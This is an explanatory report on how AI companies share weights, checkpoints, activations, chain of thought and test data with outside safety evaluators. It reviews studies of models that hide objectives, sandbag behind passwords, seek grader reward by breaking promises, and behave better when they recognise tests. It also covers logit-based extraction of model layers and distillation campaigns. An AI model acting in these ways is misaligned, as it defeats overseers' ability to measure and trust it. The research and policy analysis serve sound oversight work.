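# Rules for sharing AI model internals and evaluation data with external safety researchers

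## What counts as model internals and evaluation data, and who wants to see them?

Model internals are the parts and by-products of an AI model, such as the numbers it learned in training and the values it computes while working on a question. Evaluation data are the records of testing: the questions, the model's responses, and the scores. External safety researchers (anyone outside the company who studies the model's safety, from a university student to a contracted evaluator) want both because otherwise they must trust most of what the company says about its own model. The company may have good reasons to refuse. Parts of the material could help someone mount a cyberattack or copy a commercial product, and a test is much less useful once its questions have leaked.

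### What training leaves behind

Few developers publish the full record of how a model was made, from the first dataset to the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, did so for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls this record the "model flow".

The Olmo 3 team started with the training data, cleaning a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drawing a mix of about 6 trillion from it. The data came with source code for removing duplicates, running the training and scoring the results. Pre-training came next. A model of this kind is a network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training algorithm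 adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and its pre-training took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 graphics chips.

Weights matter more than anything else a developer holds, because anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. The Olmo team saved copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. A series of checkpoints lets a researcher see when in training a behaviour appeared. Post-training took about nine more days and produced the final weights. This stage turns a raw text predictor into something people can use, through worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct results.

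A trained model produces further data each time someone runs it. It computes activations, the intermediate values in its layers, and uses them to compute logits, a raw score for each possible next token. Software converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token. Researchers can also compute gradients, which show how the result would change if a weight or an input changed slightly.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Customers seldom get the full text, called the raw chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation, reasoning tokens are not visible through the company's API, although customers pay for them as output. Anthropic's customers can get a summary, according to its documentation, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that their software sends back unchanged on the next turn.

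Evaluation data includes test questions, transcripts and scores. Companies and evaluators keep some questions secret, as a held-out test set, so that nobody can train a model on them. A transcript is the full record of the model's input and actions in one test or task. Scores summarize many transcripts in a few numbers, and a company can disclose even less than that. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of disclosure that runs from bare assertions about internal tests to full reports with transcripts. Its examples of bare assertions include OpenAI's assurance to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. With the transcripts, METR could have checked whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

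Olmo is unusually open. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a similarly open Swiss model, observes that such releases are increasingly rare and that even the strongest downloadable models typically come without their data, code or training recipes. Training data is among the things companies guard most closely, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose. Companies publish test results more readily, but often with too little detail about the method for anyone to repeat the test.

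### Copies, computations and what a company can take back

Some of these artefacts are files, while others exist only when a machine computes them. This difference largely determines whether a company that regrets sharing them can do anything about it.

| Artefact | Form | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Stored files | No, once someone has a copy |
| Source code | Stored files | No, once someone has a copy |
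| Checkpoints and final weights | Stored files | No, and every copy is a working model |
| Activations, logits, gradients | Computed for each input | It can stop supplying them; recorded values remain outside |
| Raw chain of thought | Text generated for each input | It can stop supplying it; saved text remains outside |
| Test questions | Stored files | No, and a leak also spoils the test |
| Transcripts | Stored files | No, including any hazardous detail in them |
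| Scores | A few numbers | No, though they give away the least |

Weights are the hardest case for sharing rules because a developer cannot fully take them back. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, anyone who kept a copy can keep running it or repost it. The developer also cannot force a fix onto those copies, whereas a company that runs the model on its own machines can change it for every user at once.

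The table somewhat understates the risk of sharing computed values. A company can close an interface, but outsiders may already have learned a good deal from what it returned. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it returns. Files, on the other hand, don't have to leave the company for outsiders to use them. The company can keep a checkpoint on its own servers and let an evaluator query it there, or it can answer queries about a dataset without handing the dataset over.

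If test questions turn up in a model's training data, its later scores reflect memory as well as ability, and an outsider who cannot see the data has trouble telling how much of each. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards. When a model's earlier training data already contained the test, spurious rewards could improve its score as effectively as true ones.

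### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, an outsider can query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits or some activations. White-box access means full access to the weights, activations and architecture.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, added two terms. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: documentation, source code, training data, deployment details, and findings from internal tests. "De facto white-box" access lets an outsider run any process on the model, including further training, without obtaining the weights. When they compared the techniques each form of access permits, copying the model's parameters was the only one that true white-box access allowed and de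 facto access did not. This finding is useful for anyone drafting rules because no one can reverse the copying.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, gives a much longer inventory. Its table of access types has 37 entries, and only seven concern access to the system itself. These seven include the version that customers use, a version with minimal safety restrictions (so that refusals do not hide what the model can do), and the weights. Most of the others are outside-the-box access, such as logs of computing power, test results with their prompts and scoring rules, board minutes, and emails in which someone approved a release. The table also lists interviews with executives and with the employees who run particular processes, attendance at meetings, and casual conversations with staff. The list is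 this broad because Brundage and colleagues think that risk arises from a company's practices as well as its models, and that a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally.

Papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues class access to the raw chain of thought as black-box, while the glossary in Brundage and colleagues classes it as grey-box. The same glossary includes training data in white-box access. Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, says that white-box access typically excludes it. Further training on an outsider's own data is grey-box in one scheme but requires at least de facto white-box access in another. Readers therefore learn little from an evaluator's report of "grey-box access" unless it also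 lists the artefacts involved.

### Who is asking

*Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) distinguishes insiders, who work at a leading AI company, from outsiders, who do not, and calls the difference in what they can use the "model access gap". The term is a fair name for the problem, but rules need finer distinctions because outsiders do quite different jobs.

Academics choose their own questions, which may concern models in general and need not interest the company. Casper and colleagues note that most academic work on evaluating AI has historically used models with open weights, data and methods. Academics studying a closed model often need the company to keep that same model available after its successor comes out, so that others can repeat their experiments.

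Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations that assess a company's models or safety claims, usually under an agreement with the company. They tend to work before a release and under time pressure. Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In 2026 some evaluators also placed staff inside the companies as embedded assessors, working on company systems.

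Government institutes do similar testing, the best known being the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, their tests before release have found safety problems that developers then dealt with. Governments also hold classified threat intelligence that the companies lack, so government testers may know things about misuse that the developers don't.

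Unaffiliated testers, who have no agreement with anyone, look for ways around the public product's safeguards and report what they find. The Brundage table includes them only indirectly, as the people behind bug reports and vulnerability disclosures. Their most pressing need may be permission to test. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create targeted safe harbours, which are promises not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules.

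### Three regimes and three aims

A company has three broad choices for any artefact: release it publicly, withhold it from all outsiders, or offer controlled access. Under controlled access, approved people get the artefact for approved purposes and sign an agreement that restricts its use. Much of the world's human genetic data reaches scientists this way. For models, Bengio and colleagues list seven finer levels of access, from systems that outsiders cannot use in any form to those whose weights, data and code anyone may download and reuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places researcher-only access between these extremes.

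A company can run all three regimes at once for a single model. Meta published the weights of its Llama models and the code to run them, but kept the training code private. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) helps describe such combinations by splitting each decision into which part of the model the company shares, what the recipient may do with it, and who the recipient is. The label on a download page is a poor guide to all three. Apertus 1.5 has a "gated" download, but the gate records that the user accepts an acceptable-use policy, and the licence then allows that user to pass copies on, so the release is effectively public.

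Three aims shape the choice of regime: independent knowledge of whether a model is safe, prevention of misuse, and commercial secrecy. The hidden chain of thought involves all three. Anthropic explains on a support page that it encrypts Claude's reasoning to hinder distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Its stated concern is partly misuse, since a model trained this way can gain capabilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic plainly has a commercial interest too, because a distilled model may compete with the original. But the encryption also keeps evaluators from seeing the raw reasoning, which can help show whether a model that fails at a dangerous task is unable to do it or is declining to.

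The two motives for secrecy call for different remedies. A company worried about misuse needs a recipient who is honest and keeps the material secure. If the worry is competitors, honesty may not be enough, because an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Secrecy and access also conflict because stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes. De facto white-box access is attractive because it offers strong access with less of this risk.

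Kembery and colleagues accept that published weights can't be recalled, while a company that refuses access this year can grant it next year, but they question whether this makes refusal the more cautious choice. They argue that if current models carry little risk and later ones carry more, the present may be a critical period for safety research, and missing the chance to do that research would leave later models more dangerous. They also concede that, when they wrote, evidence on the risks and benefits of particular kinds of access was lacking, with a few exceptions.

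## What can researchers learn from each kind of access?

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers and reviewed 66 safety papers to see what access each had used. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten studied openly released models, five used a company's API, and only one had internal access to its model. The sample leans towards industry because it started from the publications of five companies and research groups, but seven interviewees, all academics, also said that access often determined which projects they took on. Missing information also caused mistakes. One author attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned after publication that it had received no such training.

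Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would supply logits, a choice of sampling methods (the rules that pick each next token), stable model versions, and families of models that differ in size or training. It would also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on the researcher's own examples. But they found that ordinary queries were enough for much of the work of measuring what a model could do.

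Casper and colleagues were more critical of query-only access in 2024, arguing that an auditor may never find the input that triggers a hidden behaviour because a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Gradients help an auditor search for such inputs, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses. Several groups have since measured how much this extra access helps, and the benefit varies greatly with the question being studied.

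### Answers, scores and hidden layers

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) repeated the same audits while varying how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries they could make, and how large a detector they could train. The detector, or probe, is a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see as input and outputs a verdict.

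Their first audit measured unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers. The quantity of interest was the gap between two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

More queries cut the error in the auditor's estimate of the gap by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can calculate it. Logits still reduce the number of samples an auditor needs. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor who saw only a classifier's decisions needed 2,349 samples on average for one model and dataset, compared with 708 with logits.

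The second audit tested whether a company was cheating by answering queries with the model's responses to other inputs. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Each additional kind of internal access helped, except access to the middle layer. The layer closest to the input was especially useful, probably because it retains traces of the input that later layers lose. Black-box access can therefore settle a question about fairness only if the auditor already trusts the company to return the model's real answers.

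For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 transcripts, probes scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A company could therefore provide most of the benefit by exposing a single layer, at least for the kind of lie the probe was trained on.

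### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in 2025 to test whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score responses during training, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later built an open copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Its training led it to insert pointless decimals ("July has 31.0 days"), recommend films and urge people to vote.

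*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes four teams that investigated a model without knowing its objective. The three teams that found the objective had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes the three teams' success largely to samples of the training data.

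Four teams are too few to settle the question. Only one team worked without the data, and it also lacked the weights, so the game can't show which of the two would have helped it more. That team may also just have been weaker. No one can rerun the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by having AI agents play instead, since an agent can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The keys to winning were a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools, which try to turn a model's activations into something people can understand. The agents are imperfect substitutes for people. Anthropic developed and tested them on the same game, and they sometimes lost track of a long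 investigation in a way that a person wouldn't.

### Looking for an ability that a model conceals

A model may also do badly on a test that it could pass, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team of three or four people had to identify the ones that were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as frequent double negatives.

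The blue team first spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes improved the benign models too.

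Fine-tuning therefore seems good for finding out how much a model can do, but poor for finding out whether it was hiding anything. Knowing what the model can do may be enough for someone deciding whether it is too dangerous to release. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons. They also could not estimate how often any method would work, because they had only one blue team and few models.

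### Comparing checkpoints from one training run

The games so far dealt with finished models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, required checkpoints saved during OpenAI's training of its o3 model. The researchers wanted to know whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rather than to do what its developer wanted. Both motives produce the same behaviour when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers had to set up cases where the two would lead to different behaviour.

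They did this by changing what the model believed. Simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt was unreliable, because a capable model may take the statement for a trap. Instead they made two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred some feature *f* and the developer preferred its opposite. The second copy's documents swapped the two. If *R* is the share of a copy's answers that contain *f*, the measure is:

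gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, developer doesn't) − *R*(developer wants *f*, grader doesn't)

The gap is positive when the model agrees with the grader and negative when it agrees with the developer. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that changes could still show up in features already close to 0% or 100%.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the documents said about the grader also affected the model's choices more as the run went on, on average across 14 coding tests, where the choices were as harmless as single or double quotation marks. The researchers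 checked the method on an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The average gap was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version and 86 for one trained to cheat for reward.

Researchers could not have made this comparison with the public o3, because it is a single point at the end of that training history. Open checkpoints like those of Olmo 3 would support the same experiment, but on a different training run. The checkpoints in the study had received no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate for the model that customers used. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that some quirk of the invented documents favoured the grader. Their shorter account for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends auditing checkpoints for this tendency during training, which seems right given how much changed between the early and late ones.

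### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It spoils a test if the model behaves better because of it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the UK AI Security Institute's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relies on the model to mention the test will miss most cases of evaluation awareness.

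Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need access to a model's internals. Its best evidence is an experiment on o3. When researchers deleted passages of reasoning in which the model speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Researchers cannot edit a model's reasoning this way through an ordinary API. Apollo also cites Anthropic's analysis of activations in its Mythos Preview model, which found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model expressed that awareness in 0.8%.

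Apollo therefore asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to have any steering controls that a company's own testers use. Steering means altering activations to change behaviour, in this case to suppress signs that the model thinks it is being tested. Apollo makes its money from evaluations and would benefit from this access, but the o3 experiment is still good evidence that a black-box test can make a model look safer than it is.

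It is less certain how much an evaluator could learn by reading activations. The lie probes in Goyal and colleagues' study scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. On one new type they did about as well as chance, and more training data often lowered their scores on new types. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly raised suspicion about one model, but the double negatives also triggered them. A probe for evaluation awareness could easily have the same trouble with a kind of test that wasn't in its training data.

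AuditBench is the broadest comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models and tested how often an AI investigator could identify them with different tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the internals, by having a second model write many pieces of text for the target to continue. On one of the easier groups of models, tools that used activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool gave it. A skilled person might do better with the same tools.

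Apollo's case is strongest for access that lets an evaluator intervene by editing the model's reasoning or suppressing a signal, then watch what the model does next. The case for reading a model's intentions from its activations is much weaker so far.

### Should outsiders examine the training run as well?

A second proposal, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), would extend outside scrutiny to the training itself. Apollo is worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Apollo reasons that a model can escape detection if it chooses well when to scheme and if nobody can understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. The finished model might meet both conditions even if some earlier checkpoint did not.

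Evaluators could test checkpoints, inspect the training data, or review the developer's record of what it noticed during training and how it responded. The record would help them see how often the developer intervened. If a developer sees alarming reasoning, adding examples of nicer reasoning to the training data may be sensible once. If it does this many times, the finished model's reasoning may look clean mainly because the developer kept adjusting the training until it did.

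Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, and the o3 study only partly supports the idea. Checkpoints from that run did differ in an important way, but the worrying tendency was stronger in the late checkpoint than in the early one. Apollo's argument depends on a tendency that is visible at first and later becomes hidden. Apollo also concedes that it isn't clear how to test for a schemer, even with perfect access, because none has yet been observed outside experiments. This evidence doesn't establish that training-run assessments are necessary, but a simple way to start finding out would be for a developer to run an evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and send back the results.

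### Three levels of access

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the term more concrete. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
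| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, chain of thought, versions with fewer safeguards | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, responses of safety filters | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning towards a custom goal, full access to safety filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, performance of safeguards | Detailed test methods, settings used in deployment | Breakdown of datasets, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
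| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a large jump where the decision to release depends on the results. They thought AL2 was clearly within companies' reach.

Time may be the dimension of access that companies most easily neglect, as Apollo's short look at Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. The blue team in the sandbagging game used 240 person-hours in all, about a week and a half of full-time work for four people, and still misjudged three of the five models.

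The levels are a convenient way to report what access an evaluator had, but they don't rank access by its usefulness for every question. The o3 study needed checkpoints and fine-tuning, which AL2 covers. Training data probably mattered a great deal in the auditing game, but only AL3 provides it in detail, along with activations, which were of limited help in AuditBench. Someone looking for a hidden objective might prefer AL1 and a searchable dataset to all of AL2. Charnock and colleagues allow a company to mix levels across the three dimensions, and evaluators would benefit from asking for this.

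### How far can open-weight models stand in?

Outsiders can study open-weight models without permission, but in 2023 these models were too weak for some research questions. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appeared only in the largest models, which outsiders could not study in depth. The gap between open-weight and closed models has since narrowed a great deal. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

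Much of the research on methods already uses open models. Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model from 2024, was the main target in AuditBench and one of the four models in Goyal and colleagues' lie tests. It was also the basis for the sandbagging models and the open copy of the auditing game. An open model is arguably better than a closed one for testing whether an auditing technique works at all, because other researchers can repeat the experiment.

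Studying a different model is less useful when the question concerns one particular closed model. With only the text of the replies, lie probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so access that is enough for one model may not be enough for another. Even a deliberate copy of the model can mislead researchers. Two prompting tricks had drawn information about the hidden objective from Marks and colleagues' original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they drew almost nothing from Sheshadri and colleagues' finished copy.

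A shorter lag would not solve this, because the missing evidence is often about how a closed model was trained, and no open model contains those records. Researchers can use Olmo 3's full record to study how training shapes behaviour in general, but they need a company's own checkpoints to learn what reinforcement learning did to its model.

### Five questions and the least access that answers them

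Answering the following five questions does not require a copy of a closed model's weights to leave the company. The answer to the fifth question is the most tentative, because the teams that won the auditing game had both the weights and the data.

| Research question | Least access | Why less is not enough | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a model's average predictions differ between two groups? | Many queries and their outputs | Too few outputs give a poor estimate | Whether the company returned the model's real answers |
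| How well can a model do a dangerous task at its best? | Fine-tuning on a few correct examples | Prompts did not reliably restore hidden performance | Whether an earlier low score was concealment |
| Does a model behave better because it recognises a test? | Power to edit its raw reasoning, or to steer activations if the awareness is unspoken | Reading the reasoning shows awareness but not its effect | Whether the edit or steering changed something else too |
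| Did training make a model more inclined to please its grader? | Fine-tuning on several checkpoints from the run | The finished model offers no earlier point for comparison | Whether later safety training removed the tendency |
| Did training give a model a hidden objective? | Queries and a searchable copy of the training data | The team with only an API failed | Whether the data would have been enough without the weights |

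## What harm can sharing do?

Sharing can harm the public, the company, or people who never dealt with the company or the researcher. Someone could endanger the public by using a shared model to break into a power station's computers. A rival could copy the model's programming skill and take sales from the company, though customers may get a cheaper product. Sharing training data can expose personal details of people nobody consulted. Most artefacts pose some mix of these risks, in very different proportions.

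### Weights and the LLaMA leak

Sharing weights can do the most damage to both the public and the company. The developer of a closed model typically uses filters to block dangerous requests, watches accounts for misuse, and trains the model to refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off the filters, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. People have already shared thousands of text models altered this way. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

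The same paper contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because users keep their own copies. A developer can't withdraw a checkpoint either once someone else has a copy. An early checkpoint may be less capable than the finished model, but if it has had no safety training (like the o3 checkpoints in the reward-seeking study), anyone who has it can misuse it without first removing safeguards.

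The best-known attempt to share weights only with approved researchers failed within about a week. Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the models were meant to help research, because few people could study large models closely and this held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. To prevent misuse, Meta used a non-commercial research licence and granted access case by case. Academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society could apply, and approved applicants could download the files.

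Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone uploaded a torrent of Meta's LLaMA model to 4chan, an anonymous forum, on 3 March. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy to delete. The link spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Someone proposed adding it to Meta's own GitHub page for the project. Meta replied that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would keep its open research practices.

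Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. He had a point, because criminals could ignore the licence that honest researchers without approval still had to respect.

In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, questioned Meta about the case in a letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop them passing the model on. They also asked whether it had considered giving access through an API or a restricted environment on its own systems. The senators accepted that open models let more people find and fix flaws, but they accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any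 meaningful risk assessment. Experts told VentureBeat that the letter was a threat to open-source AI at a key moment.

The senators could document only slight harm. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had taken down a chatbot built on it that gave wrong answers. Three months was too short to learn much, and misuse of a downloaded model is hard to observe. A more worrying example involved Meta's next version, Llama 2, which was openly available. The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the military's main research body, had built an intelligence tool on it. Meta's policy for Llama 3 forbids military use, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observes that such a ban is hard to enforce once a model has been released.

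Meta's approval process controlled only who received the first copies, and a better vetting form would not have given Meta control over later ones.

### What output probabilities can reveal

Logits and probabilities are far safer to share than weights, but they once revealed more than companies intended. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step in a language model's computation. A matrix *W* turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a logit for each token in the vocabulary:

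logits = *W* × internal list

The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, the model's width; it might have 100,000 tokens when *h* is a few thousand. Every set of logits is therefore a mixture of the same *h* patterns. An outsider who collects the logits for enough prompts will find that each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent sets at that point equals *h*. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047. Further algebra recovers *W* itself, apart from a transformation that the outsider cannot determine.

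The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned full sets of logits, but some returned enough information to reconstruct them. The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting its models' layers and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), major models no longer accept the queries the attack relied on.

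This mainly harmed the company. The width gives a rival a clue to the model's total size, but one layer cannot run on its own. The public faces at most an indirect danger, if knowledge of the internals makes later attacks easier. *Can Watermarking Techniques* proposes perturbing the logits slightly as a defence, but this could also make them less useful to an auditor. A company could give exact values only to evaluators it has vetted.

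Charnock and colleagues warn that access to a model's activations and gradients could create opportunities to steal its weights unless companies add safeguards. Attackers can also use gradients to find inputs that bypass the model's refusals.

### Reasoning as training material for rivals

Distillation works better with raw chain of thought than with answers alone, because the new model can also imitate the reasoning steps. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured the difference for a small model that learned to carry out tasks on websites. The model completed 41.5% of the tasks when trained on a stronger model's actions and reasoning, 33.6% when trained without the reasoning, and 26.8% when passages of reasoning were cut off at 250 characters. A rival would clearly want the reasoning, but could get a fair amount from the actions alone.

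Companies can also alter a model's outputs so that imitators learn less from them. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, analyse this as a contest between a teacher model's owner and a student model's trainer. The trainer's best reply is to concentrate on the most instructive examples:

weight of an example ∝ e^(η × its value to the student)

Here η is larger when the trainer can be more selective about examples. In one test, a small student model scored about 58% on school mathematics problems after training on the teacher's unaltered reasoning. A defence that altered the teacher's outputs cut the score to about 33% when training weighted all examples equally, but only to 51% when training favoured the instructive ones.

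A different defence, which rewrote the reasoning afterwards, had reportedly cut a student model's score from 57.7% to 8.6%. Allouah and colleagues found that the rewriting had reduced the median length of the text from 240 words to two, which would make it as useless to an auditor as to a rival. Summaries are the usual compromise, but in their tests student models still learned something from them.

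Outsiders can sometimes recover a model's reasoning even when the provider hides it. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports doing this with commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning was so terse that weaker models could only partly use it. The strongest model is therefore not necessarily the one most worth copying.

Distillation is now a dispute between governments. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US security agencies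 NSA, CISA and FBI, also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that their tactics included extracting chains of thought.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

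Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that the practice had become mainstream in Chinese industry. It adds that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, and that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. One US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

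The companies bear most of the direct loss. Anthropic's worry about copies without safeguards is reasonable when the copied ability is dangerous in itself, but much less reasonable for an ability like customer service.

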